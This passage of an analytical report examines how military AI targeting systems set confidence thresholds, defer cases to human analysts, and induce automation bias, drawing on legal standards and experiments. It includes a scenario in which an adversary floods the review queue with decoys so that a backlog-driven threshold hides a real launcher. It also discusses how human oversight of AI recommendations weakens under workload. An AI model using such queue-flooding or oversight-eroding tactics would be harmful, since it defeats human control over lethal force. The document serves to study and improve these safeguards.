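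Engineers can correct miscalibrated scores if they know the right answers. Agarwal and colleagues used about 42,000 labelled statements to sort GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins, then replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. An armed force rarely learns what an object was unless it strikes it, and may not learn even then. It could use analysts' past confirmations as the right answers, but the score would then predict what analysts confirm, including their mistakes. Pollack and colleagues raise the same difficulty with medical records, which show what people did rather than what they should have done.

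A well-calibrated system can also become miscalibrated when it moves to a new district. A score of 0.9 may be accurate where 1 object in 100 is a target. Where only 1 in 1,000 is, the same picture with the same score has about a 47% chance of being a target, even if launchers and ordinary trucks look the same as before. The odds of 9 to 1 shrink roughly tenfold because targets are about ten times rarer. Decoys, dust or a new type of civilian truck would make the problem worse. Confidence intervals don't account for these changes, since they reflect how much data the old district supplied. Until the force has confirmed cases from the new district, the right threshold is unknown, and sending more cases to people is a reasonable stopgap if there are enough people to review them.

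### Certainty standards as thresholds

Existing law and policy express how certain attackers must be in words rather than numbers. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, compare several of these standards. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", without specifying how much doubt. Under Britain's military manual, this presumption applies only when there is "substantial doubt". US rules in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the Obama administration adopted a "near certainty" standard for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

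No official table converts these phrases into probabilities. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, reports that the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its law of war manual established a presumption of civilian status. A commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* criticizes the revision for giving no precise standard for overcoming that presumption. An engineer who sets a threshold of 0.8 or 0.95 in a system that must respect "reasonable certainty" is therefore making a legal judgment.

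Under Schmitt and Schauss's formula, an attack is justified if the value of its intended effect times the probability of achieving it exceeds the value of the unintended harm times the probability of causing it. If a strike is equally likely to destroy the object whatever it is, and destroying a real target is sure to have the intended effect, this reduces to the cost-ratio rule, with C_M as the value of the effect and C_FA as the value of the harm. A fixed threshold in software would apply the formula mechanically, which Schmitt and Schauss warn against because nobody can measure those values exactly and they change from one attack to the next.

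The formula can also permit a strike on someone who is probably a civilian. If a commander values killing an insurgent leader at nine times the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, the threshold falls to 0.1. Schmitt and Schauss rule out attacks based on mere speculation but set no number. Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work they discuss, would require the attacker at least to reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, and to be more certain still if the target matters less. Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar they discuss, proposes tiers that require less evidence for enemy military equipment than for a civilian who seems to be taking part in the fighting. Separate thresholds for different kinds of target, with a minimum that applies however valuable the target is, would suit a system with fixed settings better than a new calculation for every attack.

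Civilian harm needs a separate threshold. A launcher identified with complete certainty may still stand beside an apartment block, and the identification score contains no information about the people inside. A limit on expected deaths and a limit on the chance of any deaths can lead to different decisions. A 5% chance of killing 20 people and a 50% chance of killing two both give one expected death, but only the 5% chance could plausibly count as "near certainty" that no civilian will die.

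Obama's policy required near certainty both that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. In 2017, the Trump administration reportedly lowered the requirement for the target to reasonable certainty but kept the one for civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2017). Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here’s how* describes the civilian standard as relaxed too. A later government review may explain part of the disagreement. It found that the rules for some countries often kept near certainty for women and children but accepted reasonable certainty for adult men (Common Dreams, 2021, citing the New York Times), which under the cost-ratio rule implies that mistakenly killing a man was given less weight.

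### Who may set the ratio

The threshold should be chosen by people who can be held accountable for the use of force. A government can set the minimum certainty and the limits on civilian harm, and a commander can set stricter ones. Developers can report how many false alarms and misses each setting produces, but their default setting should not become policy just because nobody changed it.

Economic estimates can inform the cost ratio but not settle it. *Double Standards* (2021) estimates the value of the civilian casualties that the near-certainty standard averted in Pakistan at $80 million to $260 million, a more than threefold range. A threefold increase in the cost ratio, from 3 to 9, raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9.

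The choice of threshold also depends on who is present to raise the harm a wrong strike would do. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm against the advice of senior officers, although the Pentagon may partly restore it. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. With fewer staff and records, a commander will find it harder to learn how often objects that scored 0.9 turned out to be civilian.

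## Thresholds that change with workload, time and risk

A fixed threshold flags the same cases no matter which analyst is on duty, whether it is the first hour of a shift or the tenth, a quiet day or an offensive. A dynamic threshold changes with conditions like these. Software may recalculate it for each new case, or an officer may switch between a few prepared settings.

| Input | How a force might measure it | What might change |
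|---|---|---|
| Workload | Number of flags waiting | Analysts see only objects with higher scores |
| Time left | Distance and speed of a missile | The veto window gets shorter |
| Stakes | Civilians thought to be nearby | A strike recommendation needs a higher score |
| Sensor quality | Dust, jamming or a failed camera | More cases go to a person |
| Fatigue | Cases an analyst has judged this shift | Cases go to a fresher analyst |

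A dynamic threshold can change the point at which a system recommends an action or refers a case to a person, or how long it waits for a veto.

A heavy workload is a good reason to change the score at which an object gets an analyst's attention, because when analysts are busy, each review keeps other cases waiting. Under the cost-ratio rule, the certainty needed for a strike should stay the same, because a wrong strike does just as much harm as before.

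### Too many flags for one analyst

In the earlier drone survey, the sensitive setting flagged 585 objects, of which 90 were targets. If a proper check takes two minutes rather than one, checking all 585 takes 19.5 hours. One analyst with eight hours has 49 seconds for each flag.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of items (V) times the time each one needs (L) must not exceed the reviewers' available time (C). Here the analyst has only 41% of the time needed. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less valid on average. Analysts who react the same way will approve more false flags.

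Suppose that an analyst with two minutes rejects 90% of the false flags, that one with 49 seconds rejects only 70%, and that both approve 90% of the real targets. If every approval leads to a strike, the possible responses compare as follows:

| Response | Analyst hours | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through all 585 flags | 8 | 81 | 149 |
| Raise the threshold to the strict setting | 4 | 63 | 5 |
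| Use three analysts | 19.5 | 81 | 50 |
| Spread the survey over two and a half days | 19.5 | up to 81 | 50 |
| Check 240 flags at random and drop the rest | 8 | 33 | 20 |
| Check 240 flags at random and approve the rest | 8 | 86 | 312 |

Raising the threshold results in 18 fewer correct strikes than a full review by three analysts, but also about 45 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice unless a missed target is at least two and a half times as bad as a wrong strike.

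If misses are that serious, adding analysts is worthwhile, provided the new ones are as good as the first, but they may not be enough for long. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. That argument concerns fields such as patents, where anyone can submit work. A military force decides how many drones it flies, so it can also limit the load by flying fewer.

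If the operation slowed from 10,000 objects a day to about 4,100, the same analyst could properly check the flags. A warehouse will still be there after a two-day delay, but a mobile launcher may have left.

Checking a random sample protects people poorly because the outcome depends on how the 345 unchecked flags are handled. About 292 of them are wrong. Approving them all causes more wrong strikes than any other response, and dropping them loses 53 targets. A sample is more useful for measuring how often the system errs.

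### Learning to defer

All these responses rely on a single score. An approach called learning to defer instead trains a model to choose, in each case, between its own answer and a person's. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to work by David Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020.

Each training example needs an image, the correct label and the label a person gave. Training then tries to minimise the average of

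(1 − g) × [person is wrong] + g × [model is wrong]

where g is the probability that the model keeps the case, and each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose that on dusty images the model is wrong 30% of the time and analysts 10% of the time. Deferring those images reduces the average loss from 0.3 to 0.1. If the model is wrong on 2% of clear images and analysts on 5%, it should keep the clear ones. A confidence threshold would let the model keep a dusty image that it wrongly scored 0.99. A trained deferral rule might still pass that image to an analyst, because analysts did better on similar ones.

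The brackets are always either 0 or 1, so a small change in the model usually doesn't affect them and doesn't show which adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag, among others, replaced them with a smooth function that training can reduce step by step.

As with a fixed threshold, a force would have to weight the two kinds of error and find enough correct labels. Most versions also assume that the person is equally accurate and available all day.

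Some language models now make a similar choice without special training. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a maze game in which either the model or a person could move on each turn. GPT-5.6 Sol always made the first move when its route was as short as the person's or shorter, and gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games where the person's route was shorter. Each time it gave the person the first move, it also recommended a direction, so the person never made that move without advice. All four players were co-authors of the paper, so the study is more a demonstration than a test.

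### When reviewers form a queue and the AI gets worse

Two 2026 models drop the assumption that the reviewer is constant and always available. One accounts for queues and the other for fatigue, but neither paper tests its model on military decisions.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, give each case a risk score s, which rises with the chance that the AI is wrong. A person should review the case if

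c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

The left side is the expected cost of leaving the case to the AI when its reliability is in state θ. On the right, c_h is the cost of a review. V(q, θ) is the total expected future cost with q cases in the queue, so the bracket is the extra cost of adding one case to the queue.

In their simulation, leaving a case with risk s to the AI carries a penalty of 50s² when the AI works normally and 100s² after its reliability has drifted. A review carries a penalty of 2. If the AI works normally and delay carries no penalty, people should review every case with a risk above √(2 ÷ 50) = 0.2. If a backlog raises the delay penalty to 6, the threshold rises to √(8 ÷ 50) = 0.4 and people review fewer cases. If the AI then becomes unreliable while the delay penalty stays at 6, the threshold falls to √(8 ÷ 100) = 0.28.

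A longer queue raises the threshold, and a less reliable AI lowers it. The second effect isn't guaranteed, because an unreliable AI also sends more cases to the queue and makes delay more harmful. Wang and Rachev have to assume that the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

They simulated the moderation of online content, with ten items arriving each minute and five reviewers who could together handle six:

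| Threshold | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The gain over the fixed threshold was very large because that threshold was poorly chosen and left the reviewers almost idle. With the same parameters, standard queueing formulas give a fixed threshold of 0.3 a cost of about 23 a minute, lower than either dynamic policy, so the simulation is weak evidence that adaptation reduces cost much. The comparison between the two dynamic policies is more informative, because using information about drift cut severe errors by almost half at nearly the same cost.

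In the model, no threshold works if the rules send people more cases than they can review. If people must see every case with a risk above 0.2, about 6.6 cases a minute reach a team that can handle six, and the queue grows without limit. Raising the cutoff to 0.25 reduces this to about 5.3 cases a minute, which the team can handle.

Any such policy depends on knowing how often the AI is wrong, and the system learns this only from cases that people review. Saketos and colleagues warn that if the AI happens to do well on its first few cases at some confidence level, the system may stop referring cases at that level and so get no evidence that could correct an overestimate of the AI's accuracy. Their algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate and relaxes it as reviewed cases accumulate. They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that the experts are always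 right. A force could get similar protection by having analysts review a small random sample of the cases that the threshold would otherwise not send them.

### When the reviewer gets tired

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a deferral rule that keeps count of how many cases the person has already judged. After a short warm-up, the person's accuracy follows

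w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) ÷ (1 + e^(k(ρ − m)))

where ρ is the number of cases judged so far, k sets how steeply accuracy falls, and m is the point at which half of the decline has happened. With a peak of 100%, a base of 70%, k = 0.1 and m = 75, accuracy is about 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. Each case that goes to the person adds one to ρ, while a case that the AI handles adds nothing. The person doesn't recover until the next session.

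Each case the system defers to the person makes them slightly worse at every later one. Training rewards correct answers and penalises the system for deferring more or less than a set budget. The resulting rule reserves the person for cases where their judgment helps most.

The gain from Zhang and colleagues' method depends on how quickly people tire. They tested it on a standard set of everyday images with a simulated person, averaging accuracy over every division of work between the person and the AI. When the person stayed accurate, the method scored 79.6, against 78.8 for the best rival. When the person's accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 steps, it scored 72.4 against 67.4.

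These tests used simulated people whose errors were random, so a tired person was as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one. One test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and the method again outperformed the alternatives.

Both models relieve people by letting the AI decide more cases. A force that requires human approval for every strike can't do that, but it can use the same signals to rotate analysts, call a break or hold low-scoring targets until the next shift.

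### Adaptive automation on ships and drones

For decades, military researchers have studied a related idea called adaptive automation, in which the computer takes over more of the work when the operator is overloaded and hands it back when the workload drops.

de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe a Dutch design for warships in which the crew and the computer each form their own view of every radar track. At the lowest level, the crew can look up the computer's view. At the next, the computer warns them when the two views differ. The two higher levels are veto mode and full automation of the task.

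Knowing when to switch is difficult. An overloaded operator probably won't find time to ask for help. Physical signs of strain appear late, and some people under strain still perform well. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore estimate workload from the number and complexity of the tracks, together with the crew's performance. They add a separate distance trigger, which activates if, for example, the crew hasn't engaged a hostile missile by a certain range. A distance trigger is easier to defend than a workload estimate, because the crew can know it in advance and investigators can check it afterwards.

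A system that moves tracks into veto mode when the crew is overloaded gives them a veto just when they have the least time to use it. This suits defence against incoming missiles much better than strikes that can wait.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested adaptive automation in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets from a drone, steered a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that moved. They worked without automation, with a target-recognition aid that was always on, or with one that came on only if they noticed too few of the changes on the map. Both kinds of aid improved situational awareness and reduced workload. The adaptive aid reduced workload and helped participants notice changes significantly more than the permanent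 one did. These measures show whether operators kept up with the mission, but operators who keep up can still accept a wrong label from the aid.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* noted that most tests of adaptive automation had taken place in laboratories, and aimed to evaluate it in a realistic command centre.

### Limits on changing the threshold

The case for dynamic thresholds is that analysts have limited attention. When their queue is short, they can look at doubtful objects that a fixed threshold would hide, and when it is long, they can concentrate on the flags most likely to matter. But changing the threshold also creates risks.

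Operators may not know which setting is active. An analyst who sees no yellow box around a truck may assume it scored below 0.8, not knowing that a backlog has raised the threshold to 0.9. A small indicator on the screen may not help. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment with a military map in which people noticed 79% of changes in an icon's position, but only 37% when something else, such as a closing window, distracted them. It is safer to make the operator acknowledge each change and to keep changes rare. To avoid switching back and forth, the system could, for example, raise the threshold when 200 flags are waiting but not lower it until the backlog has fallen to 100.

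Pressure for output can weaken reviews even if nobody is careless. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who checks an AI output only if its chance of being wrong exceeds

θ ÷ (κ × K)

Here θ is the loss from the delay that an extra hour of review causes, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. In their example, risky cases become more common, reviews take longer, and θ triples. The reviewer now does not review outputs with up to a 33% chance of error, compared with 11% before. By their formula, an output with a 50% chance of error gets 13 minutes of review instead of 46. An offensive would probably also bring a longer queue and harder cases. Commanders who want more targets can make this worse by lowering the score needed to recommend one, as Israeli forces reportedly did with Lavender.

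An adversary can exploit a threshold that rises with the backlog. Suppose an enemy puts out 300 cheap decoys that each score about 0.85. They fill the queue, the system raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, and a real launcher that scores 0.83 disappears from the screen along with them. In air defence, a swarm of decoys could push a battery from approval into veto mode and endanger friendly aircraft. Grouping near-identical objects into one review and reserving some of the analysts' time for random checks below the threshold would each make flooding harder.

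Moving thresholds also complicate investigations. After a wrong strike, an investigator needs to know what the threshold was at the time, what it was before, which input changed it and who authorised the rule for changing it. The log should record all of this, along with the objects that each change hid or revealed. Without that list of objects, nobody can work out what analysts missed because the threshold was raised.

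The strongest protection is a limit that stays the same however large the backlog grows. Wang and Rachev include a maximum risk that the AI may handle alone, which can differ for each state of reliability. A force could also set a minimum score for recommending a strike and a minimum time for reviewing each recommendation. If analysts can't keep up while meeting both minimums, the queue grows, and a commander has to find more analysts, fly fewer drones or let some targets go.

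Within those limits, the approval rules for increasing human review can differ from those for reducing it. Wang and Rachev advise operators to let software reduce human review automatically as the queue grows. That makes sense for online content, where a mistake is usually reversible. For strikes, software could increase review on its own, for instance when a sensor fails, but would need a commander's approval to reduce it. Recommendations would then wait until someone had checked them. An air-defence crew has no time to ask for approval, so its commander would have to approve the permitted range of settings, and the events that trigger each one, before the shift begins.

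## Why people defer to a machine

An analyst who has confirmed 200 yellow boxes in a row, all of them correct, has little reason to spend two minutes checking the next one. The label "launcher" also appears before the analyst has looked properly at the truck, so the analyst tends to look for signs of a launcher instead of asking what the vehicle is. The analyst may then miss a detail that doesn't fit, or notice it and assume that the system is right.

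This is how automation bias is thought to work, though the evidence is better for some steps than for others. Complacency and accepting wrong advice are separate failures. Complacency is poor monitoring, in which an operator stops watching a system, or the raw data behind it, because it usually works. Accepting wrong advice happens when an operator decides on a particular recommendation. An analyst who never looks at trucks without boxes is complacent, while one who confirms a wrong box has accepted wrong advice. An analyst who confirms a wrong box without opening the video has made both errors.

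*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence they could easily have found. In the strong form, they know of such evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper treats the weak form as much like complacency and associates it with negligence, whereas in the strong form people hand the judgment itself to the machine.

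### Early cockpit and laboratory experiments

The research began with airline cockpits. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared how crews in a flight simulator handled an engine shutdown with paper and electronic checklists. In Jovchevski and colleagues' account, the electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that electronic checklists can lead crews to rely on the displayed state of the aircraft and gather less information themselves.

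Those percentages probably come from very few people. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) appears to describe the same simulation, in which twelve airline crews used a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. If the crews were split evenly among the three checklists, 75% and 25% would mean three of four crews and one of four. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

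A larger experiment, published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, provides firmer evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, seems to describe the same study. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

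| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students did better overall with the aid because it was right 88 times, but more than half of their roughly 11 errors came from the 12 events where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. That reaction is fair if the aid's failures are the events that matter most, as they would be for a battery that detects 99 missiles and one friendly aircraft. The gap on the six unannounced events also somewhat overstates how well the students without the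 aid did, since any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They followed it over gauges they knew to be perfect, even though they believed it was wrong fairly often, which is hard to explain by excessive trust alone. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

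Skitka then tested whether a second person helps, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, although the one acting as co-pilot also had to solve arithmetic problems. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events as the students working alone, and followed about as many wrong instructions. These results cast doubt on any rule that relies on two people watching the same screen.

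### Looking without noticing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examined how people miss evidence that contradicts an automated aid. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause, and the students could check the diagnosis by clicking on individual readings before they confirmed a repair. The software logged every click. In the second of two experiments, 88 students used an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them followed it. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers asked each student what they had seen.

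Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly report what the readings showed. Only one knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. These numbers are small, but the first experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result. Of the 18 who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent longer on the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through them at their usual speed.

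Strong automation bias accounted for one case in 11. A record that an analyst opened the drone video before approving a target does not prove that the analyst took in what it showed.

Three of the four students who looked without noticing remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the real flow was much lower. Airline pilots tested by Mosier, Skitka and Heers in 1998 likewise "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. The advice seems to have shaped what people saw, or at least what they recalled. The effect of showing the advice first is less certain, because all of Manzey's students saw the diagnosis before the readings. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw any advice, so those studies probably understate the effect of a label on the screen from the start.

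The content of the advice also matters. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid named the type of icing, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when correct and worsened them when wrong, but wrong advice did more damage when it included a recommendation.

### The accuracy paradox

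If a good record makes people check a system less, they should catch a smaller share of its errors as it becomes more accurate. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors with aids that were consistently accurate.

Manzey and colleagues tested how seeing the aid fail affected students' later reliance on it. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, 9 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start. The students who had seen the early failure also checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings against 92% in the other group, even after their trust in the aid had partly recovered.

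However, the length of the aid's good record made no clear difference. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20. Whether people had ever seen a failure seems to have mattered more than how many successes they had seen. But the longest session included only two hours of work with the aid, and an analyst may use the same system for months.

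Whether a better system leads to more errors overall depends on how fast the checking declines. If a is the share of recommendations that are right and c is the share of wrong ones that the person catches, and the person never rejects a right one, the share of errors that get through is

(1 − a) × (1 − c)

A more accurate system can let more errors through if the analyst checking it catches a smaller share of them. If a system is right 90% of the time and the analyst catches 80% of its errors, 2 errors get through in every 100 recommendations. If the system improves to 95% but the analyst's catch rate drops to 50%, 2.5 get through. This effect has a limit. At 99% accuracy, only 0.8 get through even if the analyst catches one error in five. A sufficiently accurate system is therefore safer even with a poor checker, but most of the safety then comes from the system. An analyst who reviews 50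 recommendations a day from a system that is right 99.9% of the time will see a wrong one about once every 20 working days, and so gets little practice at recognising errors.

### The cost of checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that people can defer too much without misjudging anything. In their model, which builds on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out the case alone. The choice depends on five quantities:

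- P_AI, the probability that the AI's answer is right
- P_H, the probability that the person's own answer is right if they work it out
- γ, the reward for a correct decision
- β, the penalty for a wrong one
- λ, the cost of the effort, in time or concentration

The expected payoffs are:

- accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- work it out: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

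P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose that an analyst gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 9 for a wrong one and loses 1 for the effort of working out a case. The effort term is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.10, so an analyst who is right 85% of the time will accept any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. If the AI is right 76% of the time, accepting its recommendations leads to 24 errors over 100 cases instead of 15. The analyst knows exactly how accurate the AI is but has decided that avoiding nine errors isn't worth the effort of working out all 100 cases.

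Higher stakes shrink the effort term. If the penalty for a wrong decision, β, is 99 points, the term is 0.01, and the same analyst accepts only an AI that is right at least 84% of the time. But β is the penalty the analyst feels, and it may be small even for lethal decisions, because most of the harm from a wrong strike falls on other people. An analyst who never learns what a strike hit may feel little of that harm. Telling analysts the results of the strikes they approved could therefore reduce deference even if it taught them nothing about the software.

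The model assumes that people know both probabilities, and often they don't. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, relied too little on the AI when it was confident, whereas a desire to save effort would, by itself, have produced the opposite. The model also leaves out the common case in which someone starts from the advice and checks part of it. Holstein and colleagues use the model mainly to argue for changing incentives, and in their experiment a bonus for correct independent answers reduced overreliance.

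### Is it really a bias?

The analyst in that model makes worse decisions than they could but reasons soundly, so "bias" is an awkward word for the result. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two ways philosophers use the term. Some use it for any assumption, possibly a useful one, that narrows the possibilities when the evidence leaves several open. Others use it for a systematic departure from a standard of correctness. The second usage is closer to what people mean when they blame an accident on automation bias, but it requires a standard to judge decisions against.

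The obvious reason to defer to a machine is its accuracy, and by that standard deference is often right. If a system is right 95% of the time and an analyst working alone is right 85% of the time, an analyst who always follows the system makes 5 errors in 100 instead of 15. An experiment that counted only responses to wrong advice would give this analyst the worst possible score, even though always following the system is the best policy available unless the analyst can tell which recommendations are wrong.

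In Skitka's experiment, the gauges were always correct and in plain view. Few military operators have a source like that. Suppose a system gives a well-calibrated 95% probability that a track is hostile, and a radio report then suggests that the aircraft is friendly. Such reports are right 80% of the time, whether the aircraft is hostile or friendly, and don't depend on the system's data. The report cuts the odds that the track is hostile by a factor of four, from 19 to 1 to 19 to 4, or about 83%. The operator can reasonably still believe that the track is hostile, but should now hold fire if the threshold for firing is 90%. Giving the report no weight would be a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues define strong automation bias as following a system despite known contrary evidence, but this example shows that doing so is a fault only if the evidence should have changed the decision.

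Calling an error "automation bias" also attributes it to the operator when the cause may lie elsewhere. If a commander orders analysts to approve everything that scores above 0.95, their approvals show obedience and are no evidence of their judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias. They argue that if Israeli analysts had no time to verify the names that Lavender produced, the resulting deaths were due to misuse of the system, not automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt the press reports behind that example. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object to the term "over-reliance". They think it misdescribes the causes and encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of those causes.

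This is a good argument about responsibility, but it shouldn't change what a force measures. A wrong recommendation does the same damage whether the analyst who approves it is rushed or lazy, so both cases belong in the count. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to change the analyst's training, the display or the number of targets per hour.

### Workload, rank and blame

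The evidence is mixed on whether busy people defer more to software. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies from several fields with a focus on healthcare, lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that influence automation bias. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found that people made both omission and commission errors when software gave wrong advice on prescriptions, and that neither harder tasks nor interruptions made a difference. A further analysis by Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people spent less of their time verifying prescriptions when they had the software, and that less verification was associated with more errors when the software was wrong. People apparently check less whenever help is available, whether or not they are overloaded. Overload may well make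 this worse, but reducing workload probably won't eliminate it.

Time pressure may also work differently in approval and veto modes. Manzey and colleagues found that students confirmed a diagnosis sooner when the aid would then carry out the whole repair. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, which used nearly the same task, the most automated aid acted after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it, and its users spent more time checking. One possible reason is that operators in approval mode can finish sooner by approving quickly, while those in veto mode have to wait the same time however quickly they check. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and practice make the earlier result hard to interpret. If this explanation is right, a fixed minimum review time would give approval mode the same advantage.

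Blame can be added to the effort model. Suppose that an analyst who errs after working out a case alone suffers an extra penalty b, because people ask why they ignored the system. The effort term then becomes

(λ + (1 − P_H) × b) ÷ (γ + β)

With the earlier numbers and b = 10, it rises from 0.10 to 0.25, so the analyst who is right 85% of the time now accepts an AI that is right only 60% of the time. A force could produce the opposite effect by punishing people more harshly for approving bad advice, but they might then reject good advice, which is algorithm aversion with a different cause.

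No experiment described here measured b, and the evidence on accountability is inconclusive. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The effect of rank is even harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied it. A lieutenant may well hesitate to reject a target that a colonel's staff has already endorsed, but that is an inference from how armies work. Experience, which tends to come with rank, has no consistent effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions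 were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues report that among the airline pilots in the 1998 study, the more experienced ones were more likely to miss events that the automation had not announced. Expertise may help people judge advice they are looking at but not keep them watching when nothing is flagged.

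### Advice in fluent prose

Most of this research used alarms, labels or short messages. A language model can instead give an analyst a paragraph explaining why a building is probably a command post. Under the effort model, that should increase deference even if the wording has no effect, because λ is higher. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the video, but checking the paragraph means finding and reading the reports behind it. The analyst can also mistake the model's reasons for a second source. If the model wrote them to support a conclusion it had already reached, they add no new evidence, and the analyst counts the same information twice.

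It is unclear whether fluency itself persuades people. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that assured language conveys more confidence than an output deserves, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. The study shows that automation bias occurs with language models too, but not that it is worse with them. A proper test would give analysts the same wrong answer as a bare label, a label with a score, or a confident paragraph, and compare how often they accept each.

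## Experiments on decisions to use force

Most research on automation bias comes from cockpits, clinics and civilian laboratories. Since 2022, a few experiments have asked people to decide who is an enemy or whether to fire, and have given them advice that was sometimes wrong. The rates at which people deferred to the advice range from 3.9% to 67.3%, partly because the researchers counted different things.

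### Friend or enemy aircraft

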